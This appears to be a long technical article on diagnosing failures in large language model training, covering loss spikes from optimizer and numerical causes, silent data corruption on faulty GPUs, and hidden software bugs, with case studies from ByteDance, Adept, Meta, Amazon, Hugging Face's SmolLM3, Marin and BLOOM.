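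The damage can appear very late in training. Two models with 404 million weights had nearly identical losses for most of the run, until the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving and got steadily worse. Rolling back a few hundred steps would probably not help, because the logits would still be far from zero. PaLM's engineers had introduced z-loss, an extra penalty on large logits, and Chen and colleagues found that it works partly by keeping the rounding error small. They got more consistent results by replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer in the last layer.

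### When weight decay shrinks the weights too far

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step to discourage extreme values. Many layers feed into a normalization operation that cancels the effect of their weights' overall size. Halving all the weights in such a layer leaves its normalized output unchanged, so the loss does little to counteract the shrinking.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, argue that this can destabilise training. If the weights are half as large, a step of the same length changes their direction about twice as much, and the curvature of the loss becomes four times as large. In general the curvature grows as 1/‖u‖², where ‖u‖ is the overall size of the layer's weights. Gradient descent becomes unstable when η times the curvature exceeds 2, which gives a critical size:

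c* = √(ηρ/2), where ρ = ‖u‖² × curvature

For example, if η is 0.001, ‖u‖ is 10 and the curvature is 500, then ρ is 50,000 and c* is 5. As weight decay shrinks the weights from 10, the steps start to overshoot once the weights fall below 5.

In small networks, the loss spiked when the weights stayed below a closely related limit based on the curvature along the gradient. The same networks without normalization did not have these spikes. Li and colleagues also trained a language model with 187 million weights at weight decays of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the loss spiked more often with stronger decay. When they turned off decay for the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time), the loss was lower and spiked less often.

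The language-model results support the theory less strongly than the small-network results do. The formula is for plain gradient descent, but the language model used Adam with β₂ at 0.999, a setting that Bai and colleagues found prone to spikes. The weight decays of 0.5 and 1 are also far above the 0.1 common in large runs. The theory may still help engineers choose between causes, because Chen and colleagues found that weight decay delays the late failures in the last layer. If stronger decay makes the spikes come earlier, shrinking weights are the more likely cause, and if it delays them, growing logits are.

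### Monitors that react before the loss

Huang and colleagues tested whether an engineer could see a rounding fault in attention before it affected the loss. They trained a model with 8 billion weights, of which each token uses 1 billion. To create the fault, they cut the mantissas of two inputs to the backward pass of its flash attention to two bits, one bit or none.

One monitor examines how the attention weights have changed over the previous 500 steps. In a healthy run, the change is spread over many independent directions. Errors that always push the weights the same way concentrate the change in a few directions. In the run with no mantissa bits, one measure of this spread, the stable rank, had fallen to 51% of the healthy run's value by step 15,000. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96%, because the old weights masked the recent change. The loss, the gradient norm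 and the scores on a standard test all looked fine at that point, and the loss didn't turn upwards until around step 19,000.

With one mantissa bit left, the loss began to rise around step 36,000. Shortly before that, a refined version of the monitor, which tracks how queries and keys change together, was 26% below its healthy value. The team also monitored the routers, which choose the sub-networks that process each token. At step 15,000 in the worst run, the router measure was within 0.6% of normal. An engineer with both readings would therefore have known to investigate attention first.

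A warning of four thousand steps is useful, since it gives a team about 11 hours at ten seconds a step. But the monitor compared the damaged run with an undamaged run of the same model, and Huang and colleagues caution that healthy updates can also be concentrated. A team wouldn't train a second copy of a frontier model as a baseline, so it would have to use a smaller model or the earlier part of the same run. The researchers don't show that either works. The faults they tested were also much cruder than ordinary BF16 rounding, which keeps seven mantissa bits.

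*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) proposes a related warning sign, based on how closely a layer's inputs line up with the direction that its weights amplify most. Qiu and Yao used this sign to recognise failing setups sooner, which sped up their long series of reruns. The theoretical justification for it covers a simple network without attention.

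### How much this helps during a run

According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), researchers still don't know which mechanism produces the spikes in large training runs. The theories are most useful for deciding what to log and which reruns to try.

| Suspected cause | What to log | Rerun from the same checkpoint | Largest language model in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
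| Outdated average in Adam | g²/v for each layer | lower β₂ | 187 million weights |
| Growing attention scores | largest score in each head | QK-clip | Kimi K2, for the remedy only |
| Rounding in attention | spread of recent weight changes | attention output in FP32 | 8 billion, with an artificial fault |
| Rounding in the last layer | difference between BF16 and FP32 logits | last layer in FP32 | 1.4 billion |
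| Shrinking weights | size of each normalized layer's weights | no decay in the MLP blocks | 187 million |

Engineers get the most warning when the cause develops slowly. Attention scores and output logits can drift, and weights can shrink, for thousands of steps before the loss spikes, so a person has time to notice the trend and plan a restart. The size of a layer's weights is easy to compute and log, but flash attention never stores its scores, and Huang and colleagues point out that reading the largest one requires changing the attention code or repeating the calculation.

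Adam's failures come with much less warning. In the 546-billion-weight run, the early-layer gradients jumped only one step before the loss did, which is enough time for software to skip an update but not for an engineer to diagnose the problem. Bai and colleagues' most reliable curvature measure can only confirm a spike, not predict it, because it takes the lowest of three consecutive readings, including one from the following step. It also becomes computationally demanding above about 200 million weights.

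A rerun without a spike is also weak evidence by itself. In the noisy-data study, two of four runs that differed only in their seed stayed stable. If a restart has a 50% chance of avoiding the spike anyway, an engineer would need five clean restarts in a row to reduce the probability of getting that result by chance to 3%. She can learn more from one restart if she first confirms that the unchanged run spikes again at the same step. Few teams can afford many such reruns at full scale, which is why most careful experiments used small models at unusually high learning rates.

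Public records could help researchers test the slower mechanisms on large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes with logs from 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints for six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. That model has 68 checkpoints for about 17 trillion tokens of training, so they are on average at least 250 billion tokens apart. Researchers could use these checkpoints to look for shrinking weights or drifting logits, but a spike that lasts a dozen steps would fall between two of them.

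## Telling a faulty chip from a software bug

A defective chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. This can crash a program that has no bug or make the loss spike. Loss can also spike on healthy hardware, so engineers usually suspect the code or the model first. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *SDCs in the Wild* that developers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks on such problems and considered the hardware only after running out of software explanations.

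### Why nothing raises an alarm

GPUs protect stored data with error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. The codes can show that a number changed in memory, but not that the chip calculated it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found nothing unusual in their error-correction counts, temperatures or clock speeds.

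A chip can also go bad after passing its acceptance tests. Only 25% of ByteDance's cases appeared in testing before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. According to the manufacturer, this happens because long, intensive computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a ByteDance system that checks calculations while a job runs. In 35 million GPU-hours, it confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss.

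The harm a wrong bit does depends on its position. In a BF16 gradient of 0.001, flipping a mantissa bit changes the value by less than half, but flipping one exponent bit turns it into 0.256, and flipping another turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁵.

Suppose 128 copies of the model average their gradients, and all but one have the correct value. If the faulty copy has 0.256, the average is 0.003, which is three times too large but affects only one weight among billions. If it has 3.4 × 10³⁵, the square of the average overflows FP32, and the gradient norm becomes infinite. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that gradient clipping then multiplies every gradient by zero, because its scaling factor is the clipping limit divided by the norm. One wrong bit therefore makes the whole job lose that step's work.

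### A crash in correct code

One of ByteDance's crashes happened in a model that used expert parallelism. The code counts how many tokens each expert, or sub-network, will receive, to reserve space for them. It then records in a table which expert each token goes to, and later splits the data according to the counts.

Suppose four tokens should be split evenly between two experts. If a faulty chip leaves out one mark in the table, only three tokens arrive, and the program can't split three rows into two groups of two. It stops with a "shape mismatch" error at the line that does the splitting, though both that line and the line that filled in the table are correct. In the code that Zheng and colleagues print, the chip had carried out the table-filling step wrongly, and the error appeared only when the sizes failed to match.

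A second crash followed the same pattern. The code takes a remainder to keep every token number within the vocabulary's range, but the chip returned a number outside it. The program crashed a few lines later when it tried to look up that token.

An engineer who reads the error message literally will look for a bug in the splitting code, possibly for a long time, because shape mismatches very often come from programming mistakes and rarely from faulty hardware. A quicker first step is to run the same batch from the same checkpoint on other machines.

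### Ten runs from one checkpoint

ByteDance's engineers also had a job whose loss spiked, and they ran it ten times on the same cluster from the same checkpoint. Runs 1 and 2 had similar spikes, which would fit bad data, a bug or an unstable model. Runs 3 and 4 did not spike, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. The loss spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different steps from before. They stopped the job, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that one had a defective GPU.

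The pattern is good evidence against a damaged document or an ordinary bug, which should cause a failure at the same step every time. But it proves a hardware fault only if healthy machines would have produced ten identical runs, and most training jobs don't guarantee that.

One reason is that GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order can also change when a network link fails, because the communication library may choose a different route for an all-reduce. Zheng and colleagues measured small differences in the loss from this alone. In an unstable model, such a difference might decide whether the loss spikes, as the random seed did in the noisy-data experiment. A healthy cluster could easily produce a record like ByteDance's if the model it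 was training spiked in half its reruns.

Software can also fail at random. In a race condition, two operations run at the same time and the result depends on which one finishes first, so the bug may appear in one run and not in the next.

Adept, an AI company, faced the same ambiguity when the loss in one of its training runs suddenly became NaN (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023, *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*). When the team restarted the run on the same machines, the loss curve looked identical, but the NaN appeared at a different step. They found this suspicious but not conclusive, so they switched the software to a deterministic mode. The losses of different runs then matched exactly until the first NaN, which still moved from run to run. In one run, no NaN appeared at that point, but the loss differed slightly from all the others. Rounding could no longer explain the difference,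 so Adept concluded that the hardware was at fault.

With deterministic software, the possible causes lead to different results:

| Cause | Rerun on the same machines | Rerun on healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged text, ordinary bug or unstable model | same failure at the same step | same failure at the same step |
| Chip that errs occasionally | failure moves or disappears | no failure |
| Chip that errs every time | same failure at the same step | no failure |
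| Race condition or similar bug | failure may move or disappear | failure may still occur |

The last row matters because a mismatch between two supposedly identical calculations can come from software. AEGIS once raised such an alarm when the training code had read invalid input, which made a GPU program write outside its memory. Before blaming a chip, an engineer should show that the error recurs on that machine and not on others. If it also appears on other machines, the code is more likely at fault.

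### Making healthy runs identical

Deterministic replay means rerunning the same training steps so that healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit identical results. Training can still use randomness, such as in the order of the text, as long as the software can reproduce it.

To achieve this, ByteDance's engineers restore the same checkpoint, text and random numbers. They stop the GPU libraries from choosing whichever algorithm is fastest at the moment, and they rewrote the operations whose results depended on timing. They also keep the algorithm, number of channels and message order the same for each collective operation, even if the network changes.

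ByteDance leaves these settings on during normal training. If engineers switched them on only to investigate a failure, the replay might use different GPU operations from the ones that failed. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time to 30% of its former level. The time per step doesn't include the engineers' work in rewriting GPU code, and a team that uses standard settings may see a larger slowdown. Elsen and colleagues put the slowdown anywhere from negligible to large, depending on the hardware and framework. Zheng and colleagues don't break down the saving in debugging time by type of problem, so it is unclear how much of it came from hardware faults.

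Once a job is deterministic, a team can use it to test machines. Adept ran a small copy of its job on every machine separately to see whether any gave a different result. One did within 1,000 seconds. After Adept replaced that machine, the main job ran for weeks without a NaN.

Adept also began comparing checksums, short numbers computed from all the weights, across machines during training. Every machine should have the same weights after each update, so if one applies the update wrongly, its checksum differs from the rest. But once, about a third of the machines had one checksum and the rest had another, and the checksums couldn't show which group was right. Either group was too large for its machines to have made the same mistake independently.

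The way an all-reduce works explained this. In the usual version, the machines form a ring, add up the gradients piece by piece, and then pass the finished sums around. If a number changes while a finished sum is being passed, every machine further along the ring receives the wrong value, while those before it have the right one. If the error happens during the addition, all the machines receive the same wrong sum and the checksums agree. A checksum comparison therefore misses a wrong gradient, although it finds a wrong update. It also needs several machines to hold the same weights, so it doesn't work for jobs that shard everything.

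### How SDCHunter finds the chip

Testing each machine separately works only if the fault shows up in a small job. ByteDance's SDCHunter replays the real one, in two phases.

In the first phase, it splits the copies of the model into two halves and gives both halves the same text. If there are eight copies, A to H, A and E might read one batch, B and F another, and so on. The software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the data that each pipeline stage passes to the next. On healthy hardware, A's hashes match E's at every stage. If B's and F's hashes differ while all the other pairs match, the fault is in B or F. A third replay on spare machines shows which of them is wrong. ByteDance then removes that copy's machines and resumes training, usually within an hour after the first phase isolates the group.

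The second phase happens while the main job is running again. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong, and the software compares their results layer by layer. The first tensor (array of numbers) that differs points to the operation that produced it and the GPU that ran it. This takes less than another hour. The engineers then replay the failing part many times on that GPU to confirm the fault.

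SDCHunter needs two phases because detailed checks are slow. Hashing only the data that passes between ranks adds about 4% to the running time, while hashing the output of every GPU operation adds 684%. Detailed checks can also hide the fault. When ByteDance's engineers added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, presumably because the monitoring changed the timing of the work.

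By mid-2026, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents in production (Zheng and colleagues also give 40 as the number of defective GPUs). The best of the standard stress tests and other synthetic tests found 37.5% of the defective GPUs, and a popular program that multiplies matrices in a loop found 20%.

The 23 GPUs that ByteDance examined closely help explain the misses. Four of them multiplied matrices correctly in BF16 and FP16 but made errors in FP32, FP64 or both, so a test that used only 16-bit formats would have passed all four. In another three, the error rate depended on how large the input numbers were, and one GPU failed only within certain ranges.

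The detection rates also depend on which GPUs a team tests. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tests caught two of eight faulty machines, whereas ByteDance had earlier reported about 70% for a similar test. All eight had passed strict screening before they entered the cluster, so the easy-to-find faults had already been caught. Such screening can still be useful, but passing it again is only weak evidence that a machine is healthy.

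SDCHunter's score of 100% on real cases also calls for caution, because it counts only GPUs that engineers had confirmed as defective and so leaves out any fault that nobody detected. When the researchers injected faults on purpose, and so knew the true number, SDCHunter detected 91% of them.

The method assumes that at least one of the replicas it compares is healthy. If two replicas had the same fault and produced the same wrong numbers, their hashes would match and the comparison would miss the fault. Independent defects are unlikely to produce identical errors, but a software bug could, because all the replicas run the same code. Matching hashes are therefore no evidence that the software is correct.

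### How many clean replays are enough

A single mismatch that stays with one machine is strong evidence of a fault, but a clean replay is weak evidence of health. If a faulty chip errs in a share p of replays, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table gives the results, with the time they would take on one machine at ten seconds per replay.

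| Share of replays with an error (p) | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 3.5 days |
| 0.000001% | about 300 million | 95 years |

ByteDance reports rates from 100% down to the one in the last row. Zheng and colleagues estimate that at a rate of 0.01%, finding one faulty GPU by ordinary replay would take almost three times as much computing as the whole training run.

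These rates seem inconsistent with a first phase that replays fewer than 100 steps. If p is 1% per step, replaying 100 steps reveals the fault 63% of the time, and if p is 0.01%, it does so 1% of the time. The lowest rates probably refer to something much shorter than a training step, since 100 million replays would take one GPU more than three years even at one second each. A chip that errs once in 100 million small operations could still err often during training, because each step contains a great many such operations. An engineer should check what one "replay" contains before using a published value of p.

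The formula also assumes that p stays constant, but p often varies. Lei and colleagues saw gaps between errors on the same GPU ranging from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, and its fault came back a month later. A few thousand clean replays right after the reboot would have wrongly suggested that the GPU was healthy. Relying on Adept's rule of thumb, that errors usually appear within 1,000 seconds and almost never after 10,000, would also miss some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs.

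Shrinking the model to speed up the replays can hide a faulty chip. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, tested 12 faulty machines at Amazon. One machine made errors when it trained a model with a width of 2,048 but none at a width of 1,024. The smaller model may not have used the faulty circuit, or may not have worked the chip hard enough to trigger the errors.

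For rare faults, it is better to check the original calculation than to wait for the error to happen again. Training software already computes some values twice, because storing them between the forward and backward pass would take too much memory. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results. It also checks the gradients in attention. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the gradients of the value vectors must have the same total as the gradients of the attention output. For example, if two tokens have attention weights (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7) and output gradients 2 and 4, the value gradients are 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Both pairs of gradients add up to 6. If the totals differ by more than rounding can explain, the calculation went wrong.

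In production these checks slowed training by just 0.86%, partly because AEGIS applied the second kind only to a sample of operations. ByteDance later found one more faulty GPU, which the checks had missed because its error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check.

### Meta's seven hosts

Seven machines caused Meta's 37 numerical interruptions, about five each, so a team that restarts training without finding the faulty machine can expect the problem to return.

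In one of these investigations, described by Salpekar and colleagues, 32 consecutive weights out of the model's 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in a single expert in one layer. The engineers used the weights' position in the model to find the server that held them, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. The number 32 may also be a clue, because Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulates faults in a data-centre GPU at the level of logic gates, reports errors that line up with warps. Meta doesn't draw this connection.

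This shortcut works only while the damage is still in one place. After a few more steps, the bad weights would have affected the gradients of the surrounding layers. For cases without such a trace, Meta built a deterministic job that runs on one server. It saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, and a server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. To make the job deterministic, Meta turned off optimizations in flash attention, so the test doesn't run exactly the same GPU code as the real run. ByteDance's experience suggests that the test will therefore miss some faults.

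Failures on many different machines don't rule out a hardware fault either. OpenAI describes how its engineers, investigating crashes in its data infrastructure rather than in a training run, wrongly dismissed a hardware fault because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They also assumed that all the crashes had one cause, and they were stuck until they dropped that assumption. In the GPT-4.5 case, however, one bug did explain several symptoms, so engineers can't safely assume either one cause or several.

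### When the loss looks normal

The best evidence on what real faulty chips do to a model comes from an Amazon study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired each of 15 machines that had failed production tests with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair ran the same deterministic job, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

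They first trained a model with the depth and width of Llama 3 8B. To measure the error in a single step, they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every update. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. Then they stopped copying the weights and let the errors build up. The training loss on all 15 faulty machines stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy machine, but their weights moved steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. On one machine, this drift began only after 450 steps.

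The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and the gap then grows on its own. Changing the order of additions could do the same on healthy hardware. Drift in a deterministic comparison is therefore excellent evidence of a faulty chip, but it does little to show that the model is worse.

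Their fine-tuning experiments (further training of a finished model on a particular task) support this. On most faulty machines, the model scored about as well as one trained on a healthy machine, and the two models' answers differed no more than those from two healthy runs with the data in a different order. But the loss spiked on a few machines. On one, it spiked near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the final model got every question wrong. The same machine did fine on other tasks. Each experiment ran on a single machine, so the fault could affect every calculation. The results therefore don't show how often such failures would happen in a job where a faulty machine runs alongside thousands of healthy GPUs.

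Researchers who inject artificial faults can run many more experiments, though on much smaller models. Three such studies appeared in 2026: *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues), *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues), and the study by Altenbernd and colleagues.

| Study | Models with injected faults | Type of fault | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | 124 and 355 million weights | recurring errors on one of 16 GPUs, based on circuit simulations | 57–76% of 7,664 runs ended with normal prediction quality |
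| Altenbernd and colleagues | 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion | flipped bits in matrix multiplication on one GPU | only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss |
| Xia and colleagues | 124 and 135 million; 0.6 and 1 billion for the remedy | flipped bits in the outputs and gradients of each part of a layer | errors in queries and keys did the most lasting damage in the forward pass |

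All three found damage that might not show in the loss. In some of the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, the weights drifted while the loss looked the same as in a healthy run. Models of this kind with 355 million weights scored lower than the healthy model on two language tests, which is better evidence of harm than the drift itself. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults shifted the weights in every part of the calculation they tested, usually with no visible effect on the loss.

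Xia and colleagues compared the largest rise in the loss with the rise that remained at the end. Errors in the value vectors and the MLP blocks caused large jumps that soon faded. The loss ended highest after errors in the queries and keys, though it barely moved at first. These errors change which tokens the model attends to, but the softmax keeps the results within a normal range, so a check for unusually large values misses them. The researchers propose computing queries and keys twice and comparing the results. Together with two other protections, this slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

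The studies seem to disagree about the backward pass. Altenbernd's team found it far more sensitive than the forward pass, while Tyagi's team found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm. The number of GPUs may explain the difference, because Tyagi's team averaged each bad gradient with those from 15 healthy GPUs and Altenbernd's team used only one GPU. On a job with thousands of GPUs, averaging should hide even more small errors, but an infinite error stays infinite after averaging.

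The injected faults were also more frequent than most real ones. When Altenbernd's team injected a fault in one step out of ten, the final loss of the smallest model rose from 4.30 to 4.77. With a fault in one step out of a thousand, it stayed at 4.30. The team also tried repeating the latest step whenever the size of the update jumped. This brought the loss back to normal at all three model sizes and slowed training by about 1%. But the team never injected a fault during the repeated step, and a chip that errs often could spoil that step too.

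A faulty chip and an unstable model can also cause a spike together. Pei and colleagues trained the same model on their 12 faulty machines with different optimizer settings. With Adam's β₂ at 0.95, the final loss was at most 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. With β₂ at 0.999, it was up to 3.08% higher, and six machines did clearly worse. If an engineer lowers β₂ after a spike and the spikes stop, she may blame the optimizer and leave the faulty chip in the job. She could check for a faulty chip by replaying the original steps on other machines with the old setting.

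## Finding faults that the training loss does not show

Software bugs can also damage a model while its loss curve looks healthy. A falling loss shows that the model is learning, but not how low the loss would be by now if the code were correct. To notice such a fault, engineers need a point of comparison, such as an older model or text that the model never trains on.

### SmolLM3's shared random seed

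After fixing its throughput problems, Hugging Face relaunched SmolLM3 and trained it for two days with no sign of trouble in the logs. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the whole run covered 11.2 trillion tokens in 24 days, so two days of training covered a little under a trillion.

The team regularly scored SmolLM3's checkpoints on standard benchmarks and compared the scores with those of SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same stage of training. At around a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was behind, even though it had 3 billion weights and better data. Its loss was still falling, and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than the team expected. Comparing the two models' loss curves would have been unreliable, because the models split text into different tokens.

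The engineers looked for untested differences between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. They had tried out the new architecture and data in shorter runs, so they suspected the training code. The most obvious untested part was tensor parallelism, which SmolLM3 needed because each copy of the model took two GPUs, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The shorter runs had also used two GPUs per copy, and their results had seemed reasonable, but comparing those runs with each other couldn't reveal a bug they all shared.

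To test this suspicion, Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-weight model twice using SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The engineers could therefore see the fault in the loss once they had a correct run to compare it with.

They then compared the weights of the two versions and found the cause. Both tensor-parallel ranks used the same random seed, so their starting weights were related when they should have been independent.

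Suppose, for example, that a layer has four units, split evenly between two ranks. With the same seed, both ranks draw the same weights, say 0.3 and −0.5. If the input is 2, the four units output 0.6, −1.0, 0.6 and −1.0. The next layer's weights also come in matching pairs, so the first and third units have the same effect on the loss and receive the same gradient, as do the second and fourth. Every update changes both units in a pair equally, so they stay identical and the layer can compute only what a two-unit layer could.

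Hugging Face calls the starting weights "correlated" but doesn't say how similar the two halves stayed. If they stayed identical in most layers, SmolLM3 would have had roughly as many distinct weights as a model half its size. That would fit the team's observation that the model performed much like SmolLM2 and levelled off at similar points.

The engineers fixed the bug by adding each rank's number to the seed. When they repeated the small test, the versions with and without tensor parallelism matched. They also trained two models with 3 billion weights, one following the SmolLM2 recipe and one following SmolLM3's. Both now beat the 1.7-billion-weight SmolLM2, and the model trained with the SmolLM3 recipe did best. The team had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap.

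It restarted the run from the beginning and lost about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the planned training. This was sensible, because the alternative was a model that performed like SmolLM2 but needed almost twice as much computation to train.

### Marin's shifted training loss

The loss in Marin's 32B run had stopped spiking by step 160,000. The team then began a final phase of 32,000 steps with a falling learning rate and more high-quality text. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, did not change.

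If the model had become worse, it should also have predicted the validation text less well, so it was more likely that the training text had changed. Marin had seen such shifts before when it changed the mixture of datasets, but this time it hadn't changed anything, and the software took a fixed share of each batch from each dataset. The team therefore suspected the order of the text within the datasets.

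Marin shuffled each dataset with the formula

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items, x is the position in the training order, and p(x) is the item the model reads at that position. "Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If a and N have no common factor, the model reads every item exactly once.

Suppose a dataset has 20 documents. Documents 0 to 9 are encyclopedia articles, and 10 to 19 are forum posts. With a = 3 and b = 2, the first document is number 2, the next is 5, and the seventh is (3 × 6 + 2) mod 20 = 0. With four documents per batch, the order is:

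| Batch | Documents | Articles | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 14, 17, 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6, 9, 12, 15 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 18, 1, 4, 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10, 13, 16, 19 | 0 | 4 |

The last batch contains only forum posts. If these are harder to predict, the training loss rises at the end even though nothing is wrong with the model. The phases get much longer in a large dataset. With a million documents and a = 3, the model reads about 167,000 documents in a row from one half of the dataset before it reaches the other. A very large a has the same problem. With 20 documents and a = 19, the formula puts them in reverse order.

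The formula lets the software calculate any position directly, without storing a long list. Marin replaced it with a Feistel shuffle, which also does this but mixes the items better. The shuffle writes the position as a binary number and splits the digits into two halves, L and R. In each round, R becomes the new left half, and the new right half is L combined with a scrambled version of R. Each round is reversible, so two positions can never lead to the same item. After several rounds, neighbouring positions lead to items far apart.

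Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the final phase with the new shuffle. The shift did not return, and the validation losses were better. But the team had also replaced some of the data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the shuffle. A more direct test would have been to calculate which documents the model was trained on around step 190,000 and look at them. The old formula makes the calculation easy, but Marin's retrospective doesn't mention this check.

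### Leaked test questions that lowered a score

The same final phase had a second fault. Marin's model got 54.7% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems, while OLMo 2 32B, the weakest of the models it was compared with, got 76.4%. Marin's model did well on most other tests, and its GSM8K results looked much more reasonable when the team presented the questions in a different format. Because the format made such a large difference, the team looked for a cause other than poor arithmetic.

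The team found that one of its maths datasets contained GSM8K test questions. It had already changed its software to leave out the file containing them, but the cluster was still using a copy of the dataset from before the change.

Leaked questions usually raise a score because the model can memorise the answers, but in this case the leaked copy and the test had different formats. The standard test marks each calculation with tags, as in "6 × 7 = <<6*7=42>>42", while the leaked copy has no tags. A model that has memorised the leaked copy predicts "42" right after the equals sign.

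If the model gives "42" a probability of 99%, the opening tag has a probability of at most 1%, so its loss is at least −ln 0.01 = 4.6. Another model might not know the answer but give the tag a probability of 50%, because the worked examples contain tags. Its loss on the tag is only 0.7. Marin thinks that its model did badly because it gave the tagged text such a low probability. The model did better on the same questions without tags, which supports this explanation but doesn't show exactly how the low probability led to wrong answers.

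In the repeated final phase, with new maths data, the GSM8K score rose to 69.1%. The leak may not account for the whole increase, because the score also rose, from 10.4% to 15.3%, on MATH, a harder test that Marin had no reason to think had leaked. The model probably had other weaknesses in maths, since 69.1% is still below OLMo 2's score. Repeating the phase to fix both faults took 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to 17% of the finished model's training.

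An engineer who looks for leaks only when a score seems too good would have missed this one. It helps to run important tests in more than one format and to search the data that the job actually reads, including cached copies.

### Sums that stop growing

Dwarkesh repeats an unconfirmed story about GPT-4 in which the fault would be even harder to see. The original run reportedly trained slowly at first because the ranks summed their gradients in FP16, and the totals came out too small.

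In either 16-bit format, a total that grows in small steps eventually stops growing, because each new addition rounds away. For a sum of 10,000 ones, the errors would be:

| Format | Where repeated addition of 1 stalls | Result of adding 10,000 ones |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2,048 | 2,048, about 5 times too small |
| BF16 | 256 | 256, about 39 times too small |
| FP32 | 16,777,216 | 10,000, correct |

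FP16 can hold every whole number up to 2,048, so the sum stalls there and is too small by a factor of about five, not at 1,024 and by a factor of ten as Dwarkesh says. The error also depends on the order of the additions. If the chips add the ones in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on, 8,192 ones give exactly 8,192 even in FP16. Whether a real job has this error therefore depends on how its all-reduce works.

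With such a bug, the loss would keep falling, but more slowly than it should, and there might be no spike or crash. The harm comes from rounding, which shrinks some gradient totals much more than others. If every gradient came out too small by the same factor, Adam would mostly cancel the error, because it divides each gradient by its usual size. An engineer could test for this bug by saving the gradients from one step, adding them up again in FP32 and comparing the totals.

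Hugging Face engineers documented a related bug that they hit while training a model on reasoning data. They switched to a different method of distributing the work, which should have made little difference to the loss, but the loss changed dramatically. They later learned that the new method kept the weights and gradients in BF16. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate in these runs was 0.00002, so a typical Adam update would leave a weight near 0.02 unchanged.

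Dwarkesh also repeats rumours that later tokens influenced how some models processed earlier ones during training. Such a fault could make the training loss look too good, because the model gets hints that it won't have when it generates text. Validation loss might have the same flaw if the software calculates it the same way, so engineers would also need to test the model on text it generates itself.

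### TrainCheck

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLOOM's run also had a hidden bug. The run used tensor parallelism to split its large matrices across ranks, but each rank kept a full copy of the small normalization layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but they slowly drifted apart because a bug in the optimizer caused only the first rank to clip the gradients for these layers.

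The training loss looked normal. The engineers discovered the problem after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed another 9 or 12 days to deal with it (the paper gives both figures). If they had not found it, the damage would have appeared when they merged the copies into one finished model. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000.

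Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch this kind of error. It learns rules that correct training runs obey, then checks them while a new job runs. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) gives the simple example of a rule that an optimizer step should change the weights.

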